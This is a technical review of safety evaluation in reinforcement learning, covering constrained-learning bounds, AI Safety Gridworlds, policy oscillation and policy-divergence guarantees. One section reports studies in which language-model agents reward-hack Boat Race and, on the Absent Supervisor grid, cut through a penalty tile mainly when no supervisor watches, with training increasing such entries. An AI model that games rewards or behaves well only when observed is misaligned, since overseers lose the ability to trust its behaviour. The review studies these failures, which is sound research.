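Under a √K bound, the limit on the average violation halves when training is four times as long. Under the bound with exponent 0.93, which is 13/14 rounded, training has to be about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times as long. Neither bound is informative about a run of 30 episodes like the one on the 5×5 board, because the constants that such formulas leave out would dominate.

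If the total strong violation is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can use a policy that exceeds the budget by ε or more. In this sense the agent is approximately safe in most episodes. Safety in every episode would again require prior knowledge of the environment.

### Scores that the agent never sees

In a constrained problem, the agent observes its costs. Each of the nine grids in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, instead has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a *performance function*, which measures what the designers actually want and is hidden from the agent. In five of the grids the two functions differ, as they would if a designer had left something out of the reward. In the other four they are the same, and the difficulty has a different source.

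The hidden performance function scores reaching the goal and the number of steps taken as well as safety, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Two agents with equal performance scores may therefore have taken quite different risks, as may two agents with equal returns.

The island grid comes close to a constrained problem with a budget of zero. Reward and performance are the same, but the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water cell, which it should keep above zero even while it learns. Entering the water ends the episode. A2C and Rainbow, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning this task. Neither had any mechanism for using the distance signal, and the result is now mostly of historical interest. The count is available only because the experimenters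 logged water entries separately from the return. They also dropped the worst 5 of 20 runs for each agent, so the published curves look somewhat better than curves from all the runs would.

The lava grid tests whether an agent stays safe when its surroundings change. The agent learns to cross a bridge over a lava lake, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. In 100 test episodes, A2C averaged a return of −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

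These averages do not show how often the agents fell into the lava. An agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps earns −100. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses a text version of the grid, in which an agent that fell into the lava on its fifth step earned −55. If the original penalty was the same, falling in early scored far better than harmlessly bumping into a wall.

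### Training language models on the visible reward

Çağatan and Zhao studied how language models behave on these grids. Their prompts showed the grid in text characters and gave the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but no goal, rewards or rules. They first tested four models without training them, for 100 episodes per grid and at most 50 steps per episode.

The most revealing grid is Absent Supervisor, where a short route to the goal leads over a punishment tile. In half of the episodes, chosen at random, a supervisor is present, and the agent can see this. Entering the tile then costs 30 points. When the supervisor is absent, the visible reward omits the penalty, but the hidden score still includes it. The difference between the two scores therefore gives a count of danger entries:

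visible reward − hidden score = 30 × number of unpunished entries.

| Model | Mean visible reward | Mean hidden score | Unpunished entries in 100 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 45 |

With about 50 unsupervised episodes for each model, these counts are what one would expect from agents that take the shortcut almost every time. The hidden scores differ much more than the counts do, mainly because some models reached the goal more often or more quickly. GPT-4.1-mini has the lowest hidden score, yet Qwen3-235B-Instruct made more unpunished entries. (Entries under supervision lower both scores equally, so the subtraction does not reveal them.)

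Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward alone. The training method compares four attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Before training, all four models did very badly on Absent Supervisor, with hidden scores between −50 and −62.5 over 50 episodes each. An agent that wanders for 50 steps without touching the tile earns −50.

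Training raised the visible reward sharply. The hidden score of the two smallest models ended near zero. Two of the three 7-billion runs reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the third stalled. The 14-billion model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden, though its run ended before fully converging. The hidden scores rose only because the models learned to reach the goal. The 15-point gap between the two scores at both larger sizes corresponds to one unpunished entry every two episodes, or about one per unsupervised episode. Before training, the same calculation gives at most 0.2 entries per episode for any of the four models. By this count, training made the models more dangerous even though both scores improved.

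Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, used the same grid and gives the value of each route. The shortcut earns 47 without the penalty and 17 with it, and the safe route earns 41. From these numbers one can work out what three simple policies would average:

| Policy | Visible reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
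| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the safe route | 41 | 41 |

An agent that always took the shortcut could not average more than 32. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 40, so it must have avoided the tile in at least some supervised episodes while still using it in unsupervised ones. Leike and colleagues built this grid to detect this pattern, in which an agent behaves well only when observed.

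Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration. The models already know how to head for the goal, so they settle on the shortcut before trying the safe route. This can explain why a model always takes the shortcut, the worst of the three policies even by visible reward, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even a model that explored perfectly would learn to cut through whenever nobody is watching, because the shortcut then earns 6 points more than the safe route, and it would end up with a hidden score of 29 instead of 41. So it is unsurprising that none of their remedies closed the gap. They tried crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and an entropy bonus.

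In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 for each step, so moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as completing laps. Even perfect exploration would therefore give the agent no reason to prefer laps. After training, the two larger models earned about 22 visible points with a hidden score near 0. The untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did complete laps, earned 24.07 visible points with a hidden score of 48.42. The visible rewards alone would have made the trained and untrained models look nearly equal.

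A separate danger signal would also have helped on the island grid, even though reward and performance are the same there. Most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Training reinforced this because an agent that dies early loses only a few points in step penalties, while one that wanders for 50 steps loses 50. Logging water entries would have made the problem obvious immediately.

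High hidden scores also need checking. On a grid with a tile that may switch the agent off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored a nearly perfect 41.27 because it did not avoid the tile. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

### Inferring rules from a one-bit warning

Gallego gave a language model agent a danger signal. After each episode, the model learned which steps were dangerous, but not why or by how much. It never saw the hidden score. After three episodes, it reviewed what had happened and wrote itself up to ten rules, which went into its prompt for the next three episodes. The model's weights did not change. Each run had three rounds, or nine episodes, and Gallego repeated it with three seeds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a comparison condition, the models reviewed their episodes the same way but received no danger signal.

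These are the median hidden scores in the final round:

| Grid | Claude, with warnings | Claude, reward only | Gemini, with warnings | Gemini, reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side Effects | 43 | 35 | 43 | 35 |
| Off Switch | 42 | 38 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent Supervisor | 25 | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 12 |
| Whisky and Gold | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

In Side Effects, where the agent has to push a box out of its way without jamming it into a corner, both models scored 8 points higher with warnings. They learned that pushing the box from the north was dangerous and pushing it from the west was safe. The warnings made no difference in Whisky and Gold, where drinking the whisky makes the agent's moves random and so lowers the visible reward too.

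The agents took very few dangerous steps during learning. In one Claude run for which Gallego reports every round, the first three episodes on each grid produced between zero and three warnings, and later rounds produced none. But these agents are hard to compare with one that starts from a blank table, because their training data included text about similar worlds and their prompts described the map and the rules of movement. Gallego found that with sparser prompts, the models could not come up with alternative routes and the warnings did not help them.

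The reward-only comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding warnings. After every episode, models in that condition read that there had been no safety warnings, even when they had done something dangerous, so some of the difference may come from false reassurance. In the Boat Race run with a published record, the decline also doesn't fit Gallego's description of it as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward. Claude's hidden score fell from 20 to −10 over three rounds, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it had reasoned its way to a worse plan rather than exploited the reward.

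Absent Supervisor shows that the number of danger entries recorded depends on how danger is defined. Gallego's text gives a score of 41 for both models, but in the results table Claude's three seeds scored 17, 25 and 41. The seed that scored 25 received no warnings in its final round, and its visible and hidden scores were equal. An average of 25 over three episodes is consistent with one safe trip worth 41 and two trips over the punishment tile worth 17 each. Those two trips would have triggered no warning, because the warning appears only when the hidden score falls below the visible reward, and the visible reward already includes the penalty when the supervisor is present.

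Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, hidden scores fell by 15% on average, but on Absent Supervisor a false-alarm rate of only 20% cut the score from 41 to 17. Missed warnings have not been tested, but Gallego expects them to do more harm than false alarms. A model can discount a warning that does not fit the pattern, but it gets no information when a dangerous step passes without one.

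## Policy oscillation: measuring drops between iterations

When a paper reports the return for every iteration, readers can see each time an agent did worse after an update. In *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Matsubara call any such drop policy oscillation. Older research uses the term more narrowly, for an agent that cycles endlessly among the same policies. This can happen even when nothing in the task is random, and every policy in the cycle may be bad.

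### How an agent can cycle among policies

Many algorithms are versions of *policy iteration*, in which the agent repeatedly estimates the value of each state under its current policy, then switches to the greedy policy for those estimates. If it keeps exact values in a table, it stops only at an optimal policy. On larger problems it has to approximate the values, so changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

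In *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2010), Bertsekas says he first described the resulting cycles at a workshop in April 1996. That year, Gordon found that Sarsa can also switch between policies forever. According to *Does DQN Learn?* (2022), Gordon's task had only one decision, between two actions in the start state.

In a survey of approximate policy iteration, Bertsekas (2011) gives a two-state example, adapted here to use rewards instead of costs and specific numbers. In state 1, the agent can stay and earn 1, or move to state 2 and earn nothing. From state 2 it always returns to state 1 and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and moving back and forth is worth 0. The agent has only one adjustable number, r, and estimates the value of state 1 as r and the value of state 2 as 2r.

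1. Suppose the agent starts by always moving. It earns nothing, so r = 0. Staying now looks better, at 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 against 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the agent switches to staying.
2. Staying is worth 10, so r = 10. This pushes the estimate for state 2 up to 20, although its true value is 9. Moving now looks better, at 0.9 × 20 = 18 against 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the agent switches back.

Staying looks better when r is below about 1.11, and moving looks better when r is above it. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) uses the term *greedy region* for a set of value estimates that all lead to the same greedy policy. (Policy churn is related to policy oscillation but distinct from it.) An agent settles on a policy only if the estimates it gets from following that policy lie in the policy's own region. In the example, staying gives r = 10, which lies in the region for moving, and moving gives r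 = 0, which lies in the region for staying. There are finitely many greedy policies and each one determines the next, so an agent that never reaches a stable policy must eventually cycle.

The policy still oscillates if the agent adjusts r in smaller steps. While the agent stays, r rises towards 10. Once r passes 1.11, the agent starts moving and r falls back towards 0. As the steps shrink, r converges to 1.11 while the policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this combination, known as *chattering*, as peculiar. A plot of r would look like successful learning, even though 1.11 is not the value of either policy.

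Cycling also weakens the theoretical guarantee on performance. If every value estimate is within δ of the true value and the agent settles on one policy, that policy is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) worse than the best one. If the agent isn't guaranteed to settle, the bound is 2γδ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, these bounds are 18δ and 180δ. Bertsekas notes that the larger bound tends to be pessimistic in practice.

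### Settling on the worst policy

Policies can oscillate partly because agents learn most about the states they visit most. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) illustrates this with four states and two actions, left and right. An agent that always goes right spends 89% of its time in the last state and 0.1% in the first. The approximation therefore fits the last two states much better than the first two, and the resulting estimates make "always left" look best. The reverse happens when the agent always goes left, so it alternates between two poor policies. When the calculation gave all four states equal weight, the agent found the optimal policy in two updates.

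Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show that the same mechanism can lead an agent to settle on the worst policy available. Their agent makes one choice, left or right, and then passes through two more states. Going right has a return of 2 and going left a return of 0. The first state on each path shares its estimate with the second state on the other path. These are the true values:

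| Example | Left path, first state | Left path, second state | Right path, first state | Right path, second state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oscillating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst case | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In the oscillating example, an agent that goes left learns the values 0 and 1. The first state on the right also gets a value of 1 through the shared estimate, so right looks better. An agent that goes right learns 2 and 3, and the first state on the left gets a value of 3, so left looks better. The agent therefore keeps switching direction, and its return alternates between 0 and 2.

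The worst case differs in only one number. An agent that goes left now estimates the value of the first state on the right as −1, so it keeps going left. An agent that goes right still estimates the value of the first state on the left as 3, so it switches to left and stays there. Whichever direction it starts with, the agent ends with the inferior policy, even though its estimates for the better path were exact while it was taking that path.

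Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic algorithms 30 times each. All three consistently ended with the inferior policy in the worst-case example. In the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching, while the actor-critic algorithms, which adjust an explicit policy in small steps, settled on a random mixture of left and right. A small neural network with four hidden units learned to perform well on versions of both tasks. With only two hidden units, it usually ended with the inferior policy in the worst-case example, and in 7 of 30 runs it oscillated instead. The problem therefore depends on how much the agent can represent. The examples prove that the problem can occur but do not show how common it is.

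A measure of drops would wrongly rank the worst-case agent above the oscillating agent. The oscillating agent's return falls by 2 in every second iteration but averages 1. The worst-case agent's return drops at most once and then stays at 0.

Bertsekas proved that policy iteration avoids these cycles and ends at a single policy if states share estimates in groups and the weights of the states do not depend on the current policy. Young and Sutton also group states this way, but their weights depend on the agent's visits. Fixed weights, however, can limit how good the agent becomes. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* still lists oscillation and convergence to the worst policy among the difficulties of approximation.

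### Overshooting, and the case of Tetris

Bertsekas suspected that oscillation explained why approximate policy iteration did poorly at Tetris. Using 22 features of the board, it scored a few thousand points, while a random search over weights for the same features scored 600,000 to 900,000.

In 2011, Wagner tested this suspicion in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* and found little support for it. Oscillations occurred, but with suitable settings they were mostly temporary. The calculations had also become so unstable that tiny errors in the data could grow by a factor of a billion, and Wagner considers this the more likely cause of the low scores. A falling or disappointing learning curve therefore doesn't prove that an agent is cycling.

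Wagner also explains the cycles as overshooting. A greedy update amounts to an infinitely long step in a direction that improves the policy. This is harmless if the best policy always takes the same action in each state. But suppose an agent can't tell two cells apart and has to go left in the first and right in the second. A policy that always picks the same direction never succeeds, while one that picks each direction half the time succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. A greedy agent overshoots this mixed policy at every update.

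Softer updates, which keep some probability on every action, can stop the oscillation. But Wagner (2013), in *Optimistic Policy Iteration and Natural Actor-Critic*, proved that a large class of such methods cannot converge to an optimal policy when they rely on approximation, except in one pathological case. Designers who use these methods must accept either a risk of oscillation or a somewhat suboptimal policy.

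On the 5×5 grid, CVI, SPI and CPP store values in tables, so estimates shared between states cannot cause cycles. The oscillation Zhu and Matsubara measured there is therefore oscillation in their own broad sense, and Bertsekas's theory explains little of it.

### Two formulas for the size of the drops

Let R(K) be the return at iteration K. For CPP and SPI, this is the return of the mixed policy. Zhu and colleagues consider only the iterations after which the return falls, so that R(K+1) − R(K) is negative, and summarise these drops in two ways:

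largest drop = max |R(K+1) − R(K)|

root-sum-square = √( sum of (R(K+1) − R(K))² )

Take a run of six episodes on the 5×5 board with these returns:

−3.0, −1.0, −1.8, −0.2, −0.8, 0.2

The return falls twice, from −1.0 to −1.8 and from −0.2 to −0.8. The largest drop is 0.8, and the root-sum-square is

√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0.

The root-sum-square formula does not divide by the number of drops, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as measuring average oscillation. The average drop here is 0.7. If the run were longer and contained each of the two drops four times, the average and the largest drop would stay the same, but the root-sum-square would double to 2.0. An agent that trains longer can therefore get a worse value without becoming less stable, so readers should compare values only between runs with the same number of iterations.

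The root-sum-square also depends on how quickly a decline happens. A fall of 1 in a single iteration gives 1, while the same fall spread evenly over ten iterations gives √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.32.

Smoothing can remove drops altogether. Averaging each return in the example with the next one gives

−2.0, −1.4, −1.0, −0.5, −0.3,

which has no drops at all. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, warn that this kind of smoothing is common in published curves. Their own unsmoothed curves show agents that balance a simulated pendulum perfectly at one evaluation and fail badly at a later one. (Averaging over trials before calculating the drops can hide them too.)

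### Danger without drops, and drops without danger

Oscillation values measure changes in return, so they can be a poor measure of how much danger an agent was in. Suppose an agent on the 5×5 board takes the same 8-step route through one danger cell in all 30 episodes, without slipping. Its return is −0.8 every time, so both oscillation measures are 0, even though the agent entered the danger cell 30 times.

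Conversely, when moves slip, the return can drop between episodes even though the policy has not changed. Suppose an agent follows a fixed, sensible policy whose route has four steps beside a danger cell. At a slip probability of 10%, it has a 12.7% chance of at least one entry per episode, as calculated earlier. Ignoring the steps lost to slips and the rare double entries, each episode returns either 0.2 or −0.8. The return drops whenever a bad episode follows a good one, with probability 0.873 × 0.127, or about 11%. Over 30 episodes, that makes about three drops of 1 each, and a root-sum-square of √3 ≈ 1.7.

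An agent can get a worse oscillation value by becoming safer. If it switches from the 8-step route through danger to a safe 20-step detour, its return falls from −0.8 to −1.0, which counts as a drop of 0.2. Switching back to the dangerous route later raises its return, so no drop is counted.

| Behaviour on the 5×5 board | Danger entries | Largest drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same route through one danger cell, 30 episodes | 30 | 0 |
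| Fixed policy with slips, 30 episodes | about 4 | 1 |
| Switch from the dangerous route to the detour | from 1 per episode to 0 | 0.2 |
| Switch from the detour to the dangerous route | from 0 per episode to 1 | 0 |

Experimenters can reduce the problem of slips by testing each policy several times. Tessler and colleagues averaged 100 test episodes at every evaluation, so any remaining drop was probably a real decline. For the fixed policy above, averaging 100 episodes would shrink the typical difference between two evaluations to about 0.05. But testing 30 policies this way takes 3,000 episodes and would cause about 400 danger entries, compared with 4 during training. On a real machine, these tests would be far more dangerous than the training. On a board this small, experimenters can avoid the tests by calculating each policy's expected return.

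Slips can inflate the published oscillation values of CVI, SPI and CPP in the same way, because each iteration was a single episode. All three algorithms faced the same slip probability, so slips alone are unlikely to explain why CVI oscillated more than CPP. But slips do make it hard to interpret the values as a measure of bad updates.

### The oscillation table for Atari games

Zhu and colleagues report oscillation values for five Atari video games, where neural networks replace the tables. Each entry below gives the root-sum-square and then the largest drop, both in game points. MDQN is a strong algorithm that also limits how far the policy moves in one update. PPO and A2C are standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience.

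| Game | CPP | CVI | MDQN | PPO | A2C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | 151 / 59 | 77 / 6 | 129 / 51 | 74 / 16 | 218 / 52 |
| Seaquest | 622 / 561 | 449 / 361 | 2149 / 2141 | 68 / 9 | 98 / 15 |
| Space Invaders | 89 / 42 | 83 / 51 | 77 / 16 | 72 / 7 | 48 / 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 249 / 26 | 292 / 98 | 202 / 52 | 280 / 36 | 395 / 249 |
| Beam Rider | 460 / 292 | 220 / 105 | 220 / 149 | 74 / 33 | 87 / 34 |

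The root-sum-square exceeds the largest drop in every entry, so it cannot be an average. For CPP on Ms. Pac-Man, it is almost ten times the largest drop. That ratio requires at least one run with 92 or more drops, so the value reflects many small declines.

CVI is CPP without mixing, so comparing the two should show what mixing contributes. In the table, CPP oscillated more than CVI on four of the five games by the root-sum-square and on three by the largest drop. The exception by the root-sum-square is Ms. Pac-Man, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a simple game where learning is unlikely to oscillate and mixing isn't really necessary. According to the accompanying text, CVI generally had lower final scores and higher oscillation values than CPP, but the table contradicts the claim about oscillation.

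The paper's case for CPP over MDQN rests mainly on Seaquest, where MDQN's root-sum-square of drops is more than three times CPP's. Nearly all of that value comes from one very large drop, and MDQN ran into numerical problems near the end of training on that game. MDQN had the lower root-sum-square on the other four games.

PPO had the lowest root-sum-square on three games, but according to Zhu and colleagues it failed to learn meaningful behaviour on any of them, so it had few points to lose. They recommend reading oscillation values together with final scores. That comparison is also the best defence of CPP, which scored higher than CVI on every game except Ms. Pac-Man and so had more points to lose. CPP finished Seaquest with about 3,000 points, which makes its root-sum-square roughly a fifth of its final score. PPO's value of 68 would be a larger share of any final score below about 330.

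Zhu and colleagues also tried a related algorithm with its mixing weight fixed at 0.01, so the policy hardly changed. It finished Seaquest with about 50 points. Cautious updates alone can prevent drops in performance without producing any improvement.

The table covers three seeds per algorithm and gives no measure of spread, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The games also have no danger cells, and the Atari version of CPP calculates its mixing weight differently from the grid version. The finding that CPP oscillated less than CVI on the 5×5 board still stands, but the table gives no reason to expect the same result on larger problems.

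### Slow declines and drawdown

Both formulas compare each iteration only with the next, so they can miss a slow decline. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose three measures of stability within a training run, one of which covers longer periods:

- *Dispersion across time* is the spread of the changes between successive evaluations. It uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, within a sliding window. Working with changes instead of returns keeps steady improvement from counting as instability.
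- *Short-term risk* is the CVaR of those changes, which is the average of the worst few.
- *Long-term risk* is the CVaR of the *drawdown*, a term from finance for the distance below the highest point so far:

drawdown at T = R(T) − highest return up to T.

Two agents on the 5×5 board show why the drawdown is useful. Both have learned an 8-step safe route with a return of 0.2, and moves do not slip. Over the next 20 updates, agent X alternates between a policy that enters danger in 10% of episodes and one that never does. Agent Y stays safe for ten updates, then its chance of entering danger once per episode rises by 10 percentage points at each update until it reaches 100%. Each point of the learning curve is the policy's expected return, so X's curve alternates between 0.1 and 0.2, while Y's falls from 0.2 to −0.8.

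| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest drop | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Root-sum-square | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Interquartile range of the last ten changes | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of changes | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of drawdowns | −0.1 | −0.95 |
| Expected danger entries, one episode per policy | 1 | 5.5 |

Zhu and colleagues' formulas and short-term risk both give the two agents identical values. Dispersion even makes Y look steadier during its decline, because its return falls by the same amount each time. Only the drawdown distinguishes them, but it still depends on the return, so an agent that has entered danger in every episode from the start has a drawdown of zero.

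Chan and colleagues also deal with the problem that weak learners look stable. They divide each measure by the range of performance, from the starting level to the 95th percentile. In tests on simulated robots with 30 runs per algorithm, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance during training, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken in that phase.

The drawdown depends on how often the experimenter evaluates the agent, so Chan and colleagues advise comparing it only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency. They expect the other measures to be unaffected as long as performance has no cyclical pattern, but policy oscillation in Bertsekas's sense is cyclical. An experimenter who evaluated agent X after every second update could find a return of 0.2 each time, and every measure in the table except the count of danger entries would then be zero.

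## Maximum divergence between successive policies

Maximum divergence measures how far the policy itself moves in an update, whereas policy oscillation measures how far the return falls. *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* plots both for the grid. One can be large while the other is small, because an agent can switch to a completely different route and earn the same return, or change one probability slightly and start losing points.

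### From one cell to the whole board

In a single cell s, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one is

D(s) = sum over actions a of new(a|s) × ln( new(a|s) / old(a|s) ).

It is zero if the two policies agree in that cell and positive otherwise. The maximum divergence is the largest D(s) on the board.

In the earlier example of a CVI update, four directions start with a probability of 0.25 each, and the agent learns that one of them leads into danger. If the update cuts that direction's probability to about 0.002, the other three rise to about 0.333 and D(s) is 0.27. With the milder settings, which cut it only to 0.11, D(s) is 0.06.

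The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the probability of one action rises from 1% to 10% and the others shrink in proportion, the formula gives 0.14, or 0.07 if the old and new policies are swapped. Zhu and Matsubara measure the new policy against the old one, while much of the literature does the opposite. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that either order works in the theory below, but a reader can't compare two published values without knowing which order each paper used.

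### How a small change limits the loss

Researchers track divergence because it limits how much worse an update can make the agent. The argument starts from the *performance difference lemma* of Kakade and Langford (2002). It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return the agent can expect if it takes that action once and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. The lemma is an exact equation:

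new return − old return = expected sum over steps t of γ^t × (advantage of the action taken at step t),

where the new policy chooses the actions. Suppose that in one cell the new policy steps into danger with probability 10% instead of 1%, and that the penalty of 1 is the only difference between the moves. The agent then loses 0.09 on average each time it visits that cell, before discounting.

The sum runs over the cells the new policy visits, but before that policy runs, an experimenter has data only from the old one. The usual estimate therefore combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's visits. This estimate is inaccurate when the new actions lead to cells the old policy rarely or never visited. If the agent now moves down instead of right, it may reach cells where the new policy behaves badly, and the estimate gives those cells little or no weight.

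The error is small if the policies are similar everywhere. SPI measures similarity by

δ = the largest value, over all cells, of the sum over actions of |new(a|s) − old(a|s)|.

Half of this sum is the *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Both papers on the grid experiment print δ with the absolute value outside the sum. This would make δ zero for any two policies, because each policy's probabilities add up to 1, and computing SPI's weight would then mean dividing by zero. The proof in the 2020 appendix correctly puts the absolute value inside the sum, so this is probably a misprint.

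Mixing the policies shrinks the error faster than it shrinks the gain. Let G be the estimated gain, meaning the advantages of the new policy's actions added up over the old policy's discounted visits. Let Δ be the largest difference between any two cells in the new policy's average advantage. If the agent puts a weight of ζ on the new policy, SPI's bound is

improvement ≥ ζ × G − ζ² × γδΔ / (2(1 − γ)²).

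The gain is proportional to ζ and the possible error to ζ², so some small weight guarantees an improvement whenever G is positive. The guarantee is largest at

ζ = (1 − γ)² × G / (γδΔ),

or at 1 if this exceeds 1.

The guarantee can delay safety improvements. Suppose the old policy reaches a cell after three moves in every episode and from there steps into danger 10% of the time. The new policy lowers this to 1% and changes nothing else. With γ = 0.95, G is about 0.077, δ is 0.18 and Δ is 0.09, so the best weight on the new policy is about 0.0125. The mixed policy still steps into danger 9.9% of the time, even though adopting the new policy in full would have been safer.

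### From SPI's bound to CPP's ceiling

CPP avoids the search for δ and Δ in three steps:

1. Action values can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between −1 and 1. This gives Δ ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ). (The −1.1 for a danger entry slightly breaks the assumption on this board.)
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives δ² ≤ 2 × maximum divergence.
3. For policies of CVI's form, and ignoring errors in the estimates, the maximum divergence at iteration K is at most 2C_K, where C_K depends only on the settings:

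C_K = (γ^(K−1) + αγ^(K−2) + … + α^(K−1)) / (τ + σ), with α = σ/(τ + σ).

(The papers define α with τ on top, which does not fit their own reward terms.) Together these steps replace δΔ by 8C_K/(1 − γ). Zhu and colleagues compare the resulting weight with older ones:

| Method | Mixing weight ζ, at most 1 | What the agent needs besides the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kakade and Langford | (1 − γ)A / (4 × largest reward) | the largest reward |
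| SPI, exact | (1 − γ)²G / (γδΔ) | a search over all cells and actions |
| SPI, approximate | (1 − γ)³G / (4γ) | nothing |
| CPP | (1 − γ)³G / (8γC_K) | τ, σ and the iteration number |

Kakade and Langford scale values and visits so that their gain A equals (1 − γ)² × G.

CPP's weight exceeds that of approximate SPI only when C_K is below 0.5. With γ = 0.95 and τ = σ = 0.5, C_K starts at 1, peaks at about 1.67 in the fourth iteration and is still 0.48 in the thirtieth. The upper bound on the divergence, 2C_K, therefore ranges from about 1 to 3.3. An agent that switches from four equally likely directions to a single certain one has a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the bound would allow even this change for most of the run.

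The factor (1 − γ)³ is the larger problem. At γ = 0.95, CPP's weight is 0.000016 × G/C_K, which is practically zero for any gain possible in the grid. If the experiment used that discount and this formula, the CPP agent would have acted almost entirely on the policy from one update earlier. The paper doesn't report the discount, so readers can't check whether this happened. Zhu and colleagues drop the factor for neural networks because it would hinder learning. They write that the grid experiment uses the formula in the table, but their pseudocode for CPP without neural networks uses an adaptive ratio instead. With that ratio, the guarantee no longer follows from the theorem.

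The 2020 version of the formula has a 2 where the later one has an 8. SPI's bound is a downward parabola in ζ, so it falls to zero at twice the best weight and is negative beyond that. When C_K replaces the searched quantities, a weight four times too large has no guarantee. The 8 agrees with the proof in both versions, so the later paper corrected an error that mattered for its central claim.

### The trust-region bound

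Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because the agent would have to store every earlier policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any two policies:

new return ≥ estimated return − (4γ/(1 − γ)²) × ε × maximum divergence,

where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. An agent that maximises the right-hand side at every update never gets worse, provided it knows the advantages exactly.

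At γ = 0.95, the coefficient 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 1,520. With advantages of up to 1, a maximum divergence of 0.01 allows the return to be 15.2 below the estimate. The discounted return on the 5×5 board cannot fall that far, because the best possible return is about 0.03 and even an agent that lost 1.1 on each of its 20 steps would earn −14.1. For the change from 1% to 10% in one cell, the bound allows a shortfall of about 108, while the actual loss is at most 0.09 per visit.

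The maximum divergence would have to stay below 0.00007 to limit the shortfall to 0.1. If two moves are equally likely, that lets each update shift their probabilities by about half a percentage point. Schulman and colleagues recognised that such small steps are not useful, so they set the divergence limit by hand in their algorithm, TRPO. They also replaced the maximum with an average over the states the agent visits, because a separate limit for every state is impractical. In their experiments the average worked about as well as the maximum.

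The bound is still the theoretical starting point, including for training language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from it but uses a sharper form of Pinsker's inequality than the 2015 paper, which halves the coefficient to 760. A divergence of 0.01 then permits a shortfall of 7.6. A fall of that size is at least possible on this board, but it is still far more than the difference between reaching the goal safely and wandering for 20 steps. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* also begins with the maximum divergence and then substitutes an average over a batch of the model's answers.

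### Large divergence without danger, and the reverse

None of these formulas contains a term for danger. The following changes each affect one cell, and the divergence compares the new policy with the old one:

| Change in one cell | Divergence | Effect on danger entries per visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step into danger rises from 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 0.09 more |
| Step into danger falls from 10% to 1% | 0.07 | 0.09 fewer |
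| Step into danger falls from 25% to 0.2% | 0.27 | 0.25 fewer |
| Two equally safe moves go from 90/10 to 10/90 | 1.76 | none |

The harmful update makes the agent ten times as likely to step into danger, but its divergence is about one-twelfth that of the harmless swap and also smaller than that of the most protective update. Treating large divergences as a warning would therefore flag the wrong updates.

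Harmless swaps are common on this board because it has many equally short routes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* calls the set of policies that have the same value in every state a *null space*, and gives the example of going up and then left instead of left and then up. An agent can switch between policies in such a set indefinitely, producing high divergence without changing its return.

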